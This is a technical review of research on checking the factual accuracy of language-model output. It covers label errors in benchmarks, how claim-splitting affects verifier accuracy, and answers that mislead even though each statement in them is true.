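Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that correcting labels can change the ranking of fact-checkers. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four language models check them. Where a model disagreed with the label and gave a sound explanation, people reviewed the example. The reviewers judged 117 labels wrong (6.7%) and 159 examples ambiguous (9.1%). After the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place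 to fifth out of nine.

But in the AggreFact-CNN sample, the original labels were mostly too strict. After correction, the number of supported examples rose from 47 to 62 and the number of unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21, with 12 examples ambiguous. The corrections therefore don't support the idea that annotators are generally too lenient. Seo and colleagues had filtered and rebalanced the examples beforehand, so their error rates don't apply to the full benchmarks.

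### How reliable are human labels?

Other rechecks have found many missed errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a review of 500 summaries that people had labelled consistent with their sources. Human reviewers checked possible errors suggested by a language model and found at least one actual error in 128 of the summaries. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines a revised version of RAGTruth that marks at least one error in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. Many of the newly marked errors are small, such as a number that doesn't quite match the source or an inference stated as fact.

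Annotators also flag correct text. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short highlights of longer descriptions, and only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Overmarking was common and was worse in one group, probably because its source texts were long and workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly.

Labelling each sentence separately avoids averaging across sentences, but it does not prevent these mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were about 77% accurate on their own and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. If mistakes are independent, annotators who are right 89% of the time will label every sentence correctly in 31% of ten-sentence responses. The benchmark's builders collected further votes when annotators disagreed, which should help.

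Experts also disagree about errors and miss some of them. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed on which sentences were hallucinated with an F1 of 0.44 to 0.80, though some datasets had only a few such sentences. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that medical experts miss both major and minor errors when they first read chatbot answers, and need to do research to find some of these errors.

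Showing annotators a model's reasoning can help, but it may also sway them. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators mostly sided with language models against the original human labels, especially when the models gave detailed explanations. The models may have been right, or the detailed explanations may have persuaded the adjudicators.

For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 short answers. An answer failed if it contradicted the reference answer or contained any false detail, even if its main point was right. Two people applying this rule agreed well (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so people can follow a strict rule when the text is short and the rule is explicit. When a model replaces the people, the labels depend heavily on the instructions.

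The models did worse when their instructions set a different standard from the human rule. When asked whether the reference supported everything in an answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers by Mistral 7B, mostly because they contained true details that weren't in the short reference. With instructions that matched the human rule, it flagged 40. The change affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, with 28 false alarms under the first instructions and 24 under the matching ones.

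### Specialists checking research reports

Long research reports are even harder to check. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral students who had published in the field they were checking. Each student wrote research questions, received reports from AI research tools, and picked the three they felt most confident about. They then judged 40 sentences per report, failing a sentence if any part was unsupported.

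These included 143 hidden test sentences with known answers. The researchers had made 120 of them false by altering real sentences, and the other 23 were true. In one false sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

The specialists got 60.8% of the test sentences right, whereas answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. They must have missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, depending on how many true sentences they got wrong. They judged one sentence at a time, so averaging over the report can't explain these misses.

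Huang and colleagues therefore treat labels as revisable, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. An AI agent checks every sentence in the benchmark.
2. If it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares this with the existing label and its justification, and accepts the change if the new evidence is stronger.
4. The agent gets its score only after these revisions.

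Over three rounds with increasingly strong agents, the accuracy of the labels on the test sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, specialists switched to the correct answer 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept their correct answer 83% of the time when the agent was wrong. Labels that both got wrong stayed wrong, because there was no disagreement to review.

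Part of the improvement may come from the specialists looking again rather than from the agents' evidence. No group of specialists got the same extra time without an agent, so the experiment can't separate the two. The revisions took fairly little time, about a third of the specialists' total.

The team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. On the 621 sentences of the revised test set, it was 83.4% accurate using GPT-4.1 and 87.2% using GPT-5. The best rival was 69.1% accurate, SAFE 55.9%, and VeriScore 52.5%. DeepFact-Eval cost about $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related sentences together cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

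The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, because it also proposed label changes in the second and third rounds. Specialists had to approve each change, but only one rival, SmolAgents (68.8% accurate), had the chance to challenge labels, in the first round. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to the agents involved, and they plan to have experts recheck it periodically.

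DeepFact-Eval also did well on labels made without it. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, and in 12 of those cases the benchmark's own evidence didn't support the label. On ExpertQA, experts rechecked 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28, though they could use language models.

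## Is splitting an answer into claims more accurate than judging it whole?

Splitting a sentence into claims often doesn't change accuracy, and with a good checker it can reduce it. Splitting a long response into sentences or short spans seems more useful, because models that give a single verdict on a whole response tend to pass flawed ones. Much of the evidence is hard to interpret, though, because the number of pieces also affects how strict a checker is. A method can look more accurate just because it passes more text.

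### What a split gains and loses

The main argument for splitting an answer into claims is that it makes each check simpler. When each claim contains only one fact, a wrong fact can't be hidden among four correct ones in the same sentence. An editor can also see which claim failed and needs fixing, and each claim can have its own search query, which helps when the evidence is spread over several pages.

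The main argument against splitting is that the splitter, usually a language model, can make mistakes before the checker runs. Take the sentence "Halvorsen, a botanist who studied in Copenhagen, published her first book in 1921". A good split gives three claims: Ines Halvorsen was a botanist, Ines Halvorsen studied in Copenhagen, and Ines Halvorsen published her first book in 1921. The first two pass and the third fails, so the sentence scores 67% under the averaging rule.

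Now suppose that she studied chemistry in Copenhagen and that her second book came out in 1921. A bad split might look like this:

| Claim | Problem with the split | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Halvorsen was a botanist | none | true |
| Ines Halvorsen was a person | repeats part of the first claim | true |
| Ines Halvorsen studied botany in Copenhagen | the sentence doesn't mention her subject | false |
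| Ines Halvorsen published a book in 1921 | "first" is missing | true |

Even a perfect checker would now score the sentence at 75%. It would fail only a claim that isn't in the sentence, and the wrong date would go undetected. Without the invented subject, the sentence would pass even under the strict rule.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) sorts such mistakes into four kinds: missing context (the lost "first"), altered meaning (the botany), needless fragments (the person), and ambiguity (a claim that begins with "She" when nothing identifies her). Missing context includes lost links between claims, such as cause and contrast, which can matter even when every claim is true.

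In one example, a response ends by naming two factors that the success of the Su-57 fighter jet will depend on. FActScore's splitter produced claims that nobody can check on their own, such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations". VeriScore's splitter left the whole sentence out. That is arguably better for a prediction, but leaving sentences out can also drop facts that need checking.

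The effect of a splitting mistake depends on the aggregation rule. In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) had GPT-4o use FActScore's instructions to split the false sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches." GPT-4o returned the original statement and the claim that Ronaldo has a team. The sentence still fails under the strict rule, but its score under the averaging rule rises from 0 to 50%.

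People and models don't always split a sentence the same way. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of the 66.

Splitting is also slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VeriFastScore* that, for an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches, and 23 more model calls to check the results. This takes about 100 seconds.

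### Experiments on how finely to split

Hu and colleagues compared using three claim splitters with judging each text whole. They tested 382 statements from Wikipedia and 184 short ChatGPT responses, and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. One of the splitters, Wice, comes from the project that collected the Wikipedia statements.

| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | Wice | FActScore's splitter |
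|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia statements | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia statements | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

They conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and longer texts but tends to hurt strong checkers. The losses are clearer than the gains. With FActScore's splitter, which produces the most claims, MiniCheck lost 9 points on the Wikipedia statements and GPT-4o mini lost 7 on the responses. The gains are about two points and could easily be due to chance with so few texts.

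Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A be the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, e the chance that a search misleads it, and E₁ and E₂ the noise added by splitting and by the extra searches. Then

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(single claim) × (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂)

Suppose e is 5%, E₁ is 8% and E₂ is 12%. If a strong checker is 80% accurate on whole texts and 88% accurate on single claims, splitting the text lowers its result from 0.76 to 0.71. If a weak checker is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on single claims, splitting raises its result from 0.57 to 0.65.

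Hu and colleagues didn't measure the noise terms, and the formula treats accuracy on one claim as if it were accuracy on the whole text. A checker that judges 88% of claims correctly gets all four claims in a text right only 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Accumulated checking mistakes could therefore explain much of the loss, even with perfect splits and searches.

Bad splits do seem to lower accuracy, however. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for mistakes in each split and correct them, GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitter and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Both corrected scores are slightly better than the score without splitting.

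Their most informative experiment controls the number of pieces. They combined one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o divide each text into an exact number of pieces. The table gives F1 scores:

| Sentences in the text | Not split | 3 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

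Hu and colleagues found that splitting a single sentence only made checking less accurate. Splitting longer texts helped, but the best number of pieces was never higher than the number of sentences. Checking was therefore most accurate when the pieces were about as long as a sentence or longer, much larger than the claims that FActScore and VeriScore check.

#### Learning when to split

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), Lu, Ziems and colleagues found that the best claim size also depends on the checker. They merged single facts into texts with up to 16 facts and measured each checker's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, but a smaller T5 model was most confident about texts with four facts.

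DyDecomp is a small program trained to decide whether to split each piece in two or leave it alone. Training rewarded it when a split made the checker more confident. On texts with two or four facts, the checker's confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with older splitters.

Accuracy rose by 0.12 on text written by PerplexityAI, but on ChatGPT's text it mostly stayed flat or fell. On four-fact texts by ChatGPT, with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 0.65 with DyDecomp and 0.84 with FActScore's splitter. Lu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's text was too hard for the checker, so higher confidence didn't lead to more accurate verdicts.

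A simpler explanation for DyDecomp's results on four-fact texts may be that it passed more texts than the older splitters. When the checker had no retrieved evidence, several of the older splitters had the same accuracy on these texts, 0.835 for ChatGPT and 0.392 for PerplexityAI. This would happen if the checker rejected every text, and if 83.5% of ChatGPT's texts were false but only 39.2% of PerplexityAI's. A method that passed more texts would then gain accuracy on PerplexityAI and lose it on ChatGPT, even if it was no better at telling true texts from false ones. DyDecomp's results fit this pattern.

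A later test of DyDecomp supports the same conclusion. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) ran it on six sets of texts, and it split each text into only 1.66 pieces on average. On BINGCHAT, a set of long Bing Chat answers, the average was 1.72. The checker then passed 93.69% of the supported responses but caught only 8.02% of the unsupported ones.

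#### A splitter trained for accuracy

Magomere and colleagues trained their own splitter, DAD, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on splits from a model fifty times larger. They then used reinforcement learning to reward well-formed claims and splits that led the checker to the right verdict.

| Splitter | Claims per text | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
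| DAD | 8.14 | 71.75% | 71.37% |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.76% | 69.55% |
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91% | 64.67% |
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.51% | 64.31% |

DAD beats VeriScore by two points with nearly the same number of claims, so the quality of the claims matters as well as their number. When three of the researchers rated splits without knowing which method had made them, FActScore's splits covered the text well but almost always contained repetition. Its claims also included a trivial one, that 12 February 2025 is a date.

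The F1 column needs some caution. Magomere and colleagues describe it as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. They report 67.6% for DyDecomp on BINGCHAT, but the recall rates above limit macro-F1 to at most 56%. The reported figure fits an F1 calculated for supported responses only, and a checker that passed every response would score about 69% on that measure. The real macro-F1 would be roughly 41% for DyDecomp and 55% for DAD, which reverses their reported order on this set. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, and DAD still ranks first overall on it.

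More importantly, the comparison has no unsplit baseline. DAD with MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 56.4% on short ChatGPT responses, while on the same kind of responses Hu and colleagues got 56.8% from MiniCheck without splitting. The two setups are similar but not identical, so the results don't rule out a benefit from DAD on such responses, but they give no sign of one.

None of the four splitters scored more than six points above guessing on BINGCHAT, and the aggregation rule may be part of the reason. Both teams combined the claim scores of a response with the harmonic mean, n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ), and passed the response if the result was above 0.5. If a response has four claims and three of them score 0.98, the fourth must score below about 0.20 for the response to fail. With thirty claims, roughly what DAD extracts from a BINGCHAT response, one bad claim must score below about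 0.03 if the rest score 0.98. A finer split therefore makes an isolated error less likely to fail the response. Under the strict rule, a finer split gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Under either rule, an experiment that varies the number of claims also varies how strict the test is.

### Is a sentence already small enough?

MiniCheck, the checker in several of these experiments, was built to judge whole sentences. To train it, Tang, Laban and Durrett (*MiniCheck*, 2024) had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a given sentence was supported only by two document sentences read together. They then removed one of the two, which left that fact, and therefore the whole sentence, unsupported. A model has to check every fact in a sentence to do well on such examples.

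Tang and colleagues tested eight checkers on sentences from ten datasets, with and without splitting. A split sentence passed only if all of its claims, usually two to four, had support. GPT-4's balanced accuracy went from 75.3% to 75.6% with splitting, while its cost rose from $107 to $212. The best MiniCheck model fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and the other six checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. They conclude that splitting isn't worth the cost for this kind of check, although it may still be needed to find the evidence.

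Zheng and Lee found a larger loss from splitting on more complex statements. They supplied the correct evidence, so poor searches couldn't be the cause. MiniCheck's average score over five tests was 73.3 when it judged each statement whole and 65.7 when it judged the pieces. The drop was largest, from 67.0 to 53.1, for statements that link four pieces of evidence. Splitting could hurt there because a piece such as "The director of the film was born in Oslo" can't be checked without the claim that identifies the film.

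Zheng and Lee's own model, also based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reasons in writing about the whole statement before giving a verdict. It averaged 82.1 on six tests, compared with 77.0 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The comparison favours their model, because they trained it on examples from the same datasets. Judging a statement whole can also involve checking its parts separately. Zheng and Lee noticed that GPT-4o, when asked to reason step by step, already goes through the key facts one at a time. It can refer to the full statement as it does so, which avoids losing information between a splitter and a checker.

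Splitting may help in some studies and not in others because they match evidence to claims differently. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves accuracy only when each claim comes with evidence chosen for it. When every claim came with the same evidence as the original statement, splitting did not help on two datasets and could lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues' test resembles this second case because they checked all the claims from a sentence against the same documents.

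These results are about checkers that compare text with evidence. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments with detectors based on repeated samples, claims were easier to score than sentences, so the best unit may depend on the kind of detector.

### One verdict or many in a single pass

A model can also return separate verdicts after reading the whole response once. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven prompts with three judge models on 402 responses that people had labelled. About 87% of the responses were accurate, meaning the document supported every claim that needed support.

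One prompt asks for a verdict on the whole response, and another asks for a verdict on each span, a short stretch of text:

| Judge | Whole response: flawed ones passed | Whole response: accurate ones failed | Each span: flawed ones passed | Each span: accurate ones failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 4% | 79% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 1% | 65% | 10% |

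All three judges were far too lenient when asked about the whole response. When asked about spans, they caught more of the flawed responses but also failed more of the accurate ones. Overall, asking about spans raised macro-F1 by 7 points for Claude and Gemini and by 12 for GPT-4o.

Raw accuracy would not have shown this, because most of the responses are accurate. GPT-4o judged about 85% of the responses correctly with the whole-response prompt and 82% with the span prompt.

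Other details of the prompt mattered as much as the size of the pieces. Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompt with the highest macro-F1 for each judge. For Gemini and GPT-4o, this was one labelled "JSON", after a structured data format, with which they passed 56% and 32% of the flawed responses. Claude did worse with that prompt than with either prompt in the table, and its best was one labelled "implicit span-level". When a double-check was added to the JSON prompt, GPT-4o passed only 18% of the flawed responses but failed 39% of the accurate ones.

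The test had only 50 or 60 flawed responses, so the share of them that a judge passed has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Most of the gaps between the two prompts are larger than that. The judge models are now old, and newer ones may be less lenient when asked for a single verdict. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same tasks but replaces the judges.

VeriFastScore saves time in a different way, by extracting and checking all the claims in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues first run a web search for each sentence of the response, then give the response and all the search results to one model trained on VeriScore's output.

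The VeriFastScore paper reports that its method is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, although the average times per response, 23 seconds for VeriFastScore and 104 for VeriScore, suggest a factor of about 4.5. VeriFastScore's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's for single responses and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. Models that haven't been trained for this task can't easily do it. GPT-4o, given three examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33 and missed 71% of the claims.

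Agreement on single claims is much weaker than the correlations suggest. Of the claims VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same verdict and 17.6% a different one, and it missed 15%. Many of these differences probably cancel out in an average, so VeriFastScore is a reasonable substitute for VeriScore when ranking models. But an editor deciding which statement to fix could easily get a different answer from each checker.

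The correlations also don't show which of the two is more accurate, because VeriScore's own verdicts were treated as the correct answers. Rajendhran reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found none that were invented, but VeriFastScore had missed claims in 29% of the 21 responses.

### Can scores from different papers be compared?

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with each of five published methods for improving factuality, then scored the results with VeriScore. They found that none of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model, and that several choices in how the results were scored changed the scores more than the training did.

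Splitting an answer into claims is one source of noise. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Comparing two models on the same prompts doesn't remove this noise, because the noise affects each response separately.

Responses without any claims cause a bigger problem. One of the five methods, FAITH, taught the model to give very short answers, often a single word. On a set of factual questions and instructions, its precision was 0.101 when Amatya and colleagues counted responses without claims as zero and 0.781 when they left them out. These two figures imply that only about 13% of FAITH's responses contained any claim. The untrained model scored 0.618, so FAITH could be far worse or clearly better depending on how responses without claims are scored.

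Measured precision also depends on the source of evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web searches, then against each person's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for the four methods that write long answers and changed their ranking. With web searches, those methods and the untrained model had all scored within 7 points of each other. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web searches had supported.

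The choice of K also affects F1@K scores. Changing the group of models used to set K moved the score by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 of the extracted claims by hand. Both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. Where the two agreed on a label, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low.

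A gap of a few points between scores in two papers is weak evidence that one model is more accurate, unless both papers used the same splitter, evidence source, checker, value of K and treatment of empty responses. If one model scores 60% against Wikipedia and another scores 75% against web searches, the first may well be more accurate. It is safer to run both models through the same pipeline and report the number of claims and the share of empty responses next to the score. Scoring each set of responses more than once would also show how much of the remaining gap comes from the splitter.

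## Can an answer mislead when every statement in it is true?

An answer can mislead when every statement in it is true if readers connect those statements in a way that the facts don't support. Checking statements one at a time assumes that a text is factual if every claim in it is factual, an assumption that *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) states explicitly. Claim-based checkers can therefore give a false account a perfect score. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary answers, because most tests use texts or prompts that researchers designed to cause the problem.

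Here are three ways it can happen:

- **Two people become one.** Suppose there was also a singer called Ines Halvorsen, who died in Oslo in 1931. "Ines Halvorsen was a botanist. She died in Oslo in 1931" contains two statements that are each true of somebody, but no such person existed.
- **The order suggests a false cause.** "Halvorsen criticised the garden's director. He dismissed her assistant." Most readers will think the director was retaliating. If the dismissal came first, they have it backwards.
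- **The conditions can't hold together.** "You can take a train that reaches Bergen before noon. You can travel at half price." Both are true, but the morning train runs only on weekdays and the half-price ticket is valid only at weekends.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) explains the second case using research on how people interpret language. When people read "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", they usually assume that the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. Linguists call this *conjunction buttressing*. If John decided before the fight, the sentence misleads even though both halves are true.

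### Two people in one biography

Merged biographies can arise when a model writes from search results about several people with the same name. Chiang and Lee collected 500 shared names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 entries per name. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages and told a model to write a biography using only those passages. Each set of passages covered about 2.2 people on average.

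Llama 2 13B wrote a biography saying that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, which combines the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a man of the same name known for American football. FActScore gives this biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, works as follows:

1. Split the response into claims.
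2. Group the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would think are about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that page only.

D-FActScore is still the share of claims that are supported. A biography of the explorer John Hemming that gave him the schooling and physics degree of two other men got 100% from FActScore and 71% from D-FActScore. A response that clearly describes two people in turn isn't penalized, because the claims about each person are grouped separately.

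Three annotators scored 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. Chiang and Lee then scored the same texts automatically, using OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

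FActScore rates these biographies 6 to 16 points higher than the human scores do. It also ranks Llama above Tulu, while D-FActScore reverses the order. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tends to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each sentence accurate, but Tulu is better at distinguishing the people from one another.

The automatic D-FActScore ranks the three models in the same order as the human one, and its scores for individual biographies correlate with the human scores at 0.75. But its scores are 4 to 8 points too high. For Llama, it lowers the score by 8.9 points, about half the 16.4 points that the human annotators took off.

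Chiang and Lee also ran the automatic version on biographies for all 500 names. The gap between the two scores was 1.5 points for ChatGPT and 8.6 for Llama 2 13B. The larger Llama 2 70B did only slightly better, with a gap of 8.4.

D-FActScore requires a source that already separates information by person. Wikipedia has a page for each person, but web search results may mix several people, and a checker would first have to work out which information belongs to whom. Because D-FActScore relies on one page, part of the gap between the two scores could come from true claims that the page doesn't mention. However, a checker that accepts support from any page also accepts facts about the wrong person.

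### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

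GPT-4o mini split each summary into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new text from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time. The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events end up in the wrong order, from 80% to 90% at the easy level down to 5% to 15% at the extreme level. The benchmark has 1,303 sources, averaging 4,200 words, with summaries of about 260 words. It also includes accurate summaries retold with devices such as flashbacks, so a checker can't simply compare the order of the sentences.

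Two annotators checked 200 of the reordered texts. They judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% at every level, and that the events were intact in at least 98%.

The table shows how well different methods tell accurate summaries from reordered ones, measured by AUROC:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (claims) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
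| Word overlap with the source | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| SummaC, learned version (sentences) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| AlignScore (sentences) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini (whole text) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore (claims and event order) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore performs at chance, as expected. The two sentence-based methods look slightly better, but they probably don't detect the order of events either. If they did, their scores should drop when fewer events are out of place, but the scores hardly change from easy to extreme. The methods may be picking up small differences in wording, as the word-overlap score seems to.

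A single judgement of the whole text does depend on order, but only weakly. GPT-4o mini did best of the ten language models that Zheng and colleagues tested this way. All ten were small or are now old, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

#### Adding a check on order

DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, divides the claims into events ("Dr. Lin submitted her resignation") and descriptions ("Octopuses have three hearts"). It checks each one against the source. It then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text being checked, and counts the pairs that differ. The score is

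DoveScore = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D

where a is the share of claims that are events, E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct. The eight events form 28 pairs. If 24 pairs are reversed, as at the easy level, O is 0.14 and the score is 0.31. If one event moves three places forward, only 3 pairs are reversed, and the score is 0.91.

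A small reordering therefore lowers the score about as much as one false alarm. An accurate summary with these ten claims would score 0.90 if the checker wrongly rejected one of the events, slightly less than the misleading version. This may be why DoveScore does badly at the extreme level, where moving a single event can still shift the blame from one person to another.

The formula can't explain the AUROC of 0.69 at the easy level. With a perfect checker, accurate summaries would score 1 and heavily reordered ones about 0.3, so the AUROC would be 1. The shortfall must come from mistakes in extracting, checking or ordering the events. Zheng and colleagues say the ordering step most needs work.

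The DoveScore paper reports that its method beats existing fine-grained methods by over 8%, based on the 8.6-point gap between DoveScore's average and AlignScore's. DoveScore beats asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text by only 1 point, although it uses the same model several times. With an average AUROC of 0.65, it still scores the reordered text higher in about 35 of every 100 pairs.

Some of the reordered texts may also contain outright false statements. The instructions told GPT-4o mini that each new event happened after everything already written, so it could have added words like "then" or "afterwards". A splitter that preserved those words would give the checker a false claim to catch. (The prompts for *VeriFact* (2025), another claim-based checker, include one that writes out such links of time and cause as extra claims.)

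### A false condition among true ones

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in scientific claims that are partly false. The most noticeable part of these "compositionally infeasible" claims is correct, but the evidence contradicts a less prominent condition.

One of their examples comes from a clinical trial for women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim has the right disease and tumour size but is wrong that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background", because the trial accepted only Japanese women. In another example, a chart shows one model clearly beating another at a single noise level, and the false claim is that it does so across most of the chart.

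Liu and colleagues started with true claims from three benchmarks covering trial reports, tables and charts. GPT-5 mini listed the basic facts behind each claim, then the relationships between those facts, then the conclusions they support. It then corrupted one relationship or conclusion, kept the basic facts unchanged, and wrote a new claim. One of the researchers removed ambiguous or accidentally true claims, leaving 583.

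They compared how often eight models rejected these claims and the benchmarks' ordinary false claims, which usually have a changed number or a swapped name. Four of the models are shown here, with the rejection rate for ordinary false claims first:

| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
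| GPT-5 mini | 91.1% → 84.7% | 92.0% → 82.5% | 84.5% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

All eight models did worse on the new claims in all three areas, by 2.0 to 26.7 points. With about 200 claims per area, a drop of less than about 5 points could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all 24 comparisons.

The models with the smallest drops aren't necessarily better at finding the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 52.6% of the true claims about charts, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Liu and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4.5's results to a general tendency to reject claims.

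#### Why do the models accept these claims?

Liu and colleagues call their explanation *salient-constraint checking*. A model checks the most prominent condition in a claim and accepts the whole claim if the evidence supports that condition. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this shortcut because the errors in their test claims are usually in the prominent part.

The paper's other experiments suggest that overlooking less prominent conditions is only part of the problem. Telling Gemini 3 Flash to list and check every part of a claim made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones. Liu and colleagues also gave the models the relevant basic facts, which brought no consistent improvement. Explaining how the facts fit together did help, and adding the correct conclusions made the models nearly perfect on trial reports and tables. The models therefore seem to have trouble combining facts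 even when they have all of them.

Splitting might help with some of these claims. A careful splitter would break the trial example into several claims. One would be that women of any ethnicity can enrol, which a single sentence in the trial report refutes. The chart example is harder because its false part is already a single claim, and a checker has to compare many points to refute it.

### What would a good split have to preserve?

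Splitting a text into pieces preserves truth if the text is true exactly when all the pieces are true. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, reviewed 121 works, including methods from logic and program verification, and found no criterion that would guarantee this. They list finding one as an open problem and suggest stating the property in a formal logic, then testing whether existing splitters satisfy it. They caution that their search wasn't exhaustive, so such a criterion may exist elsewhere.

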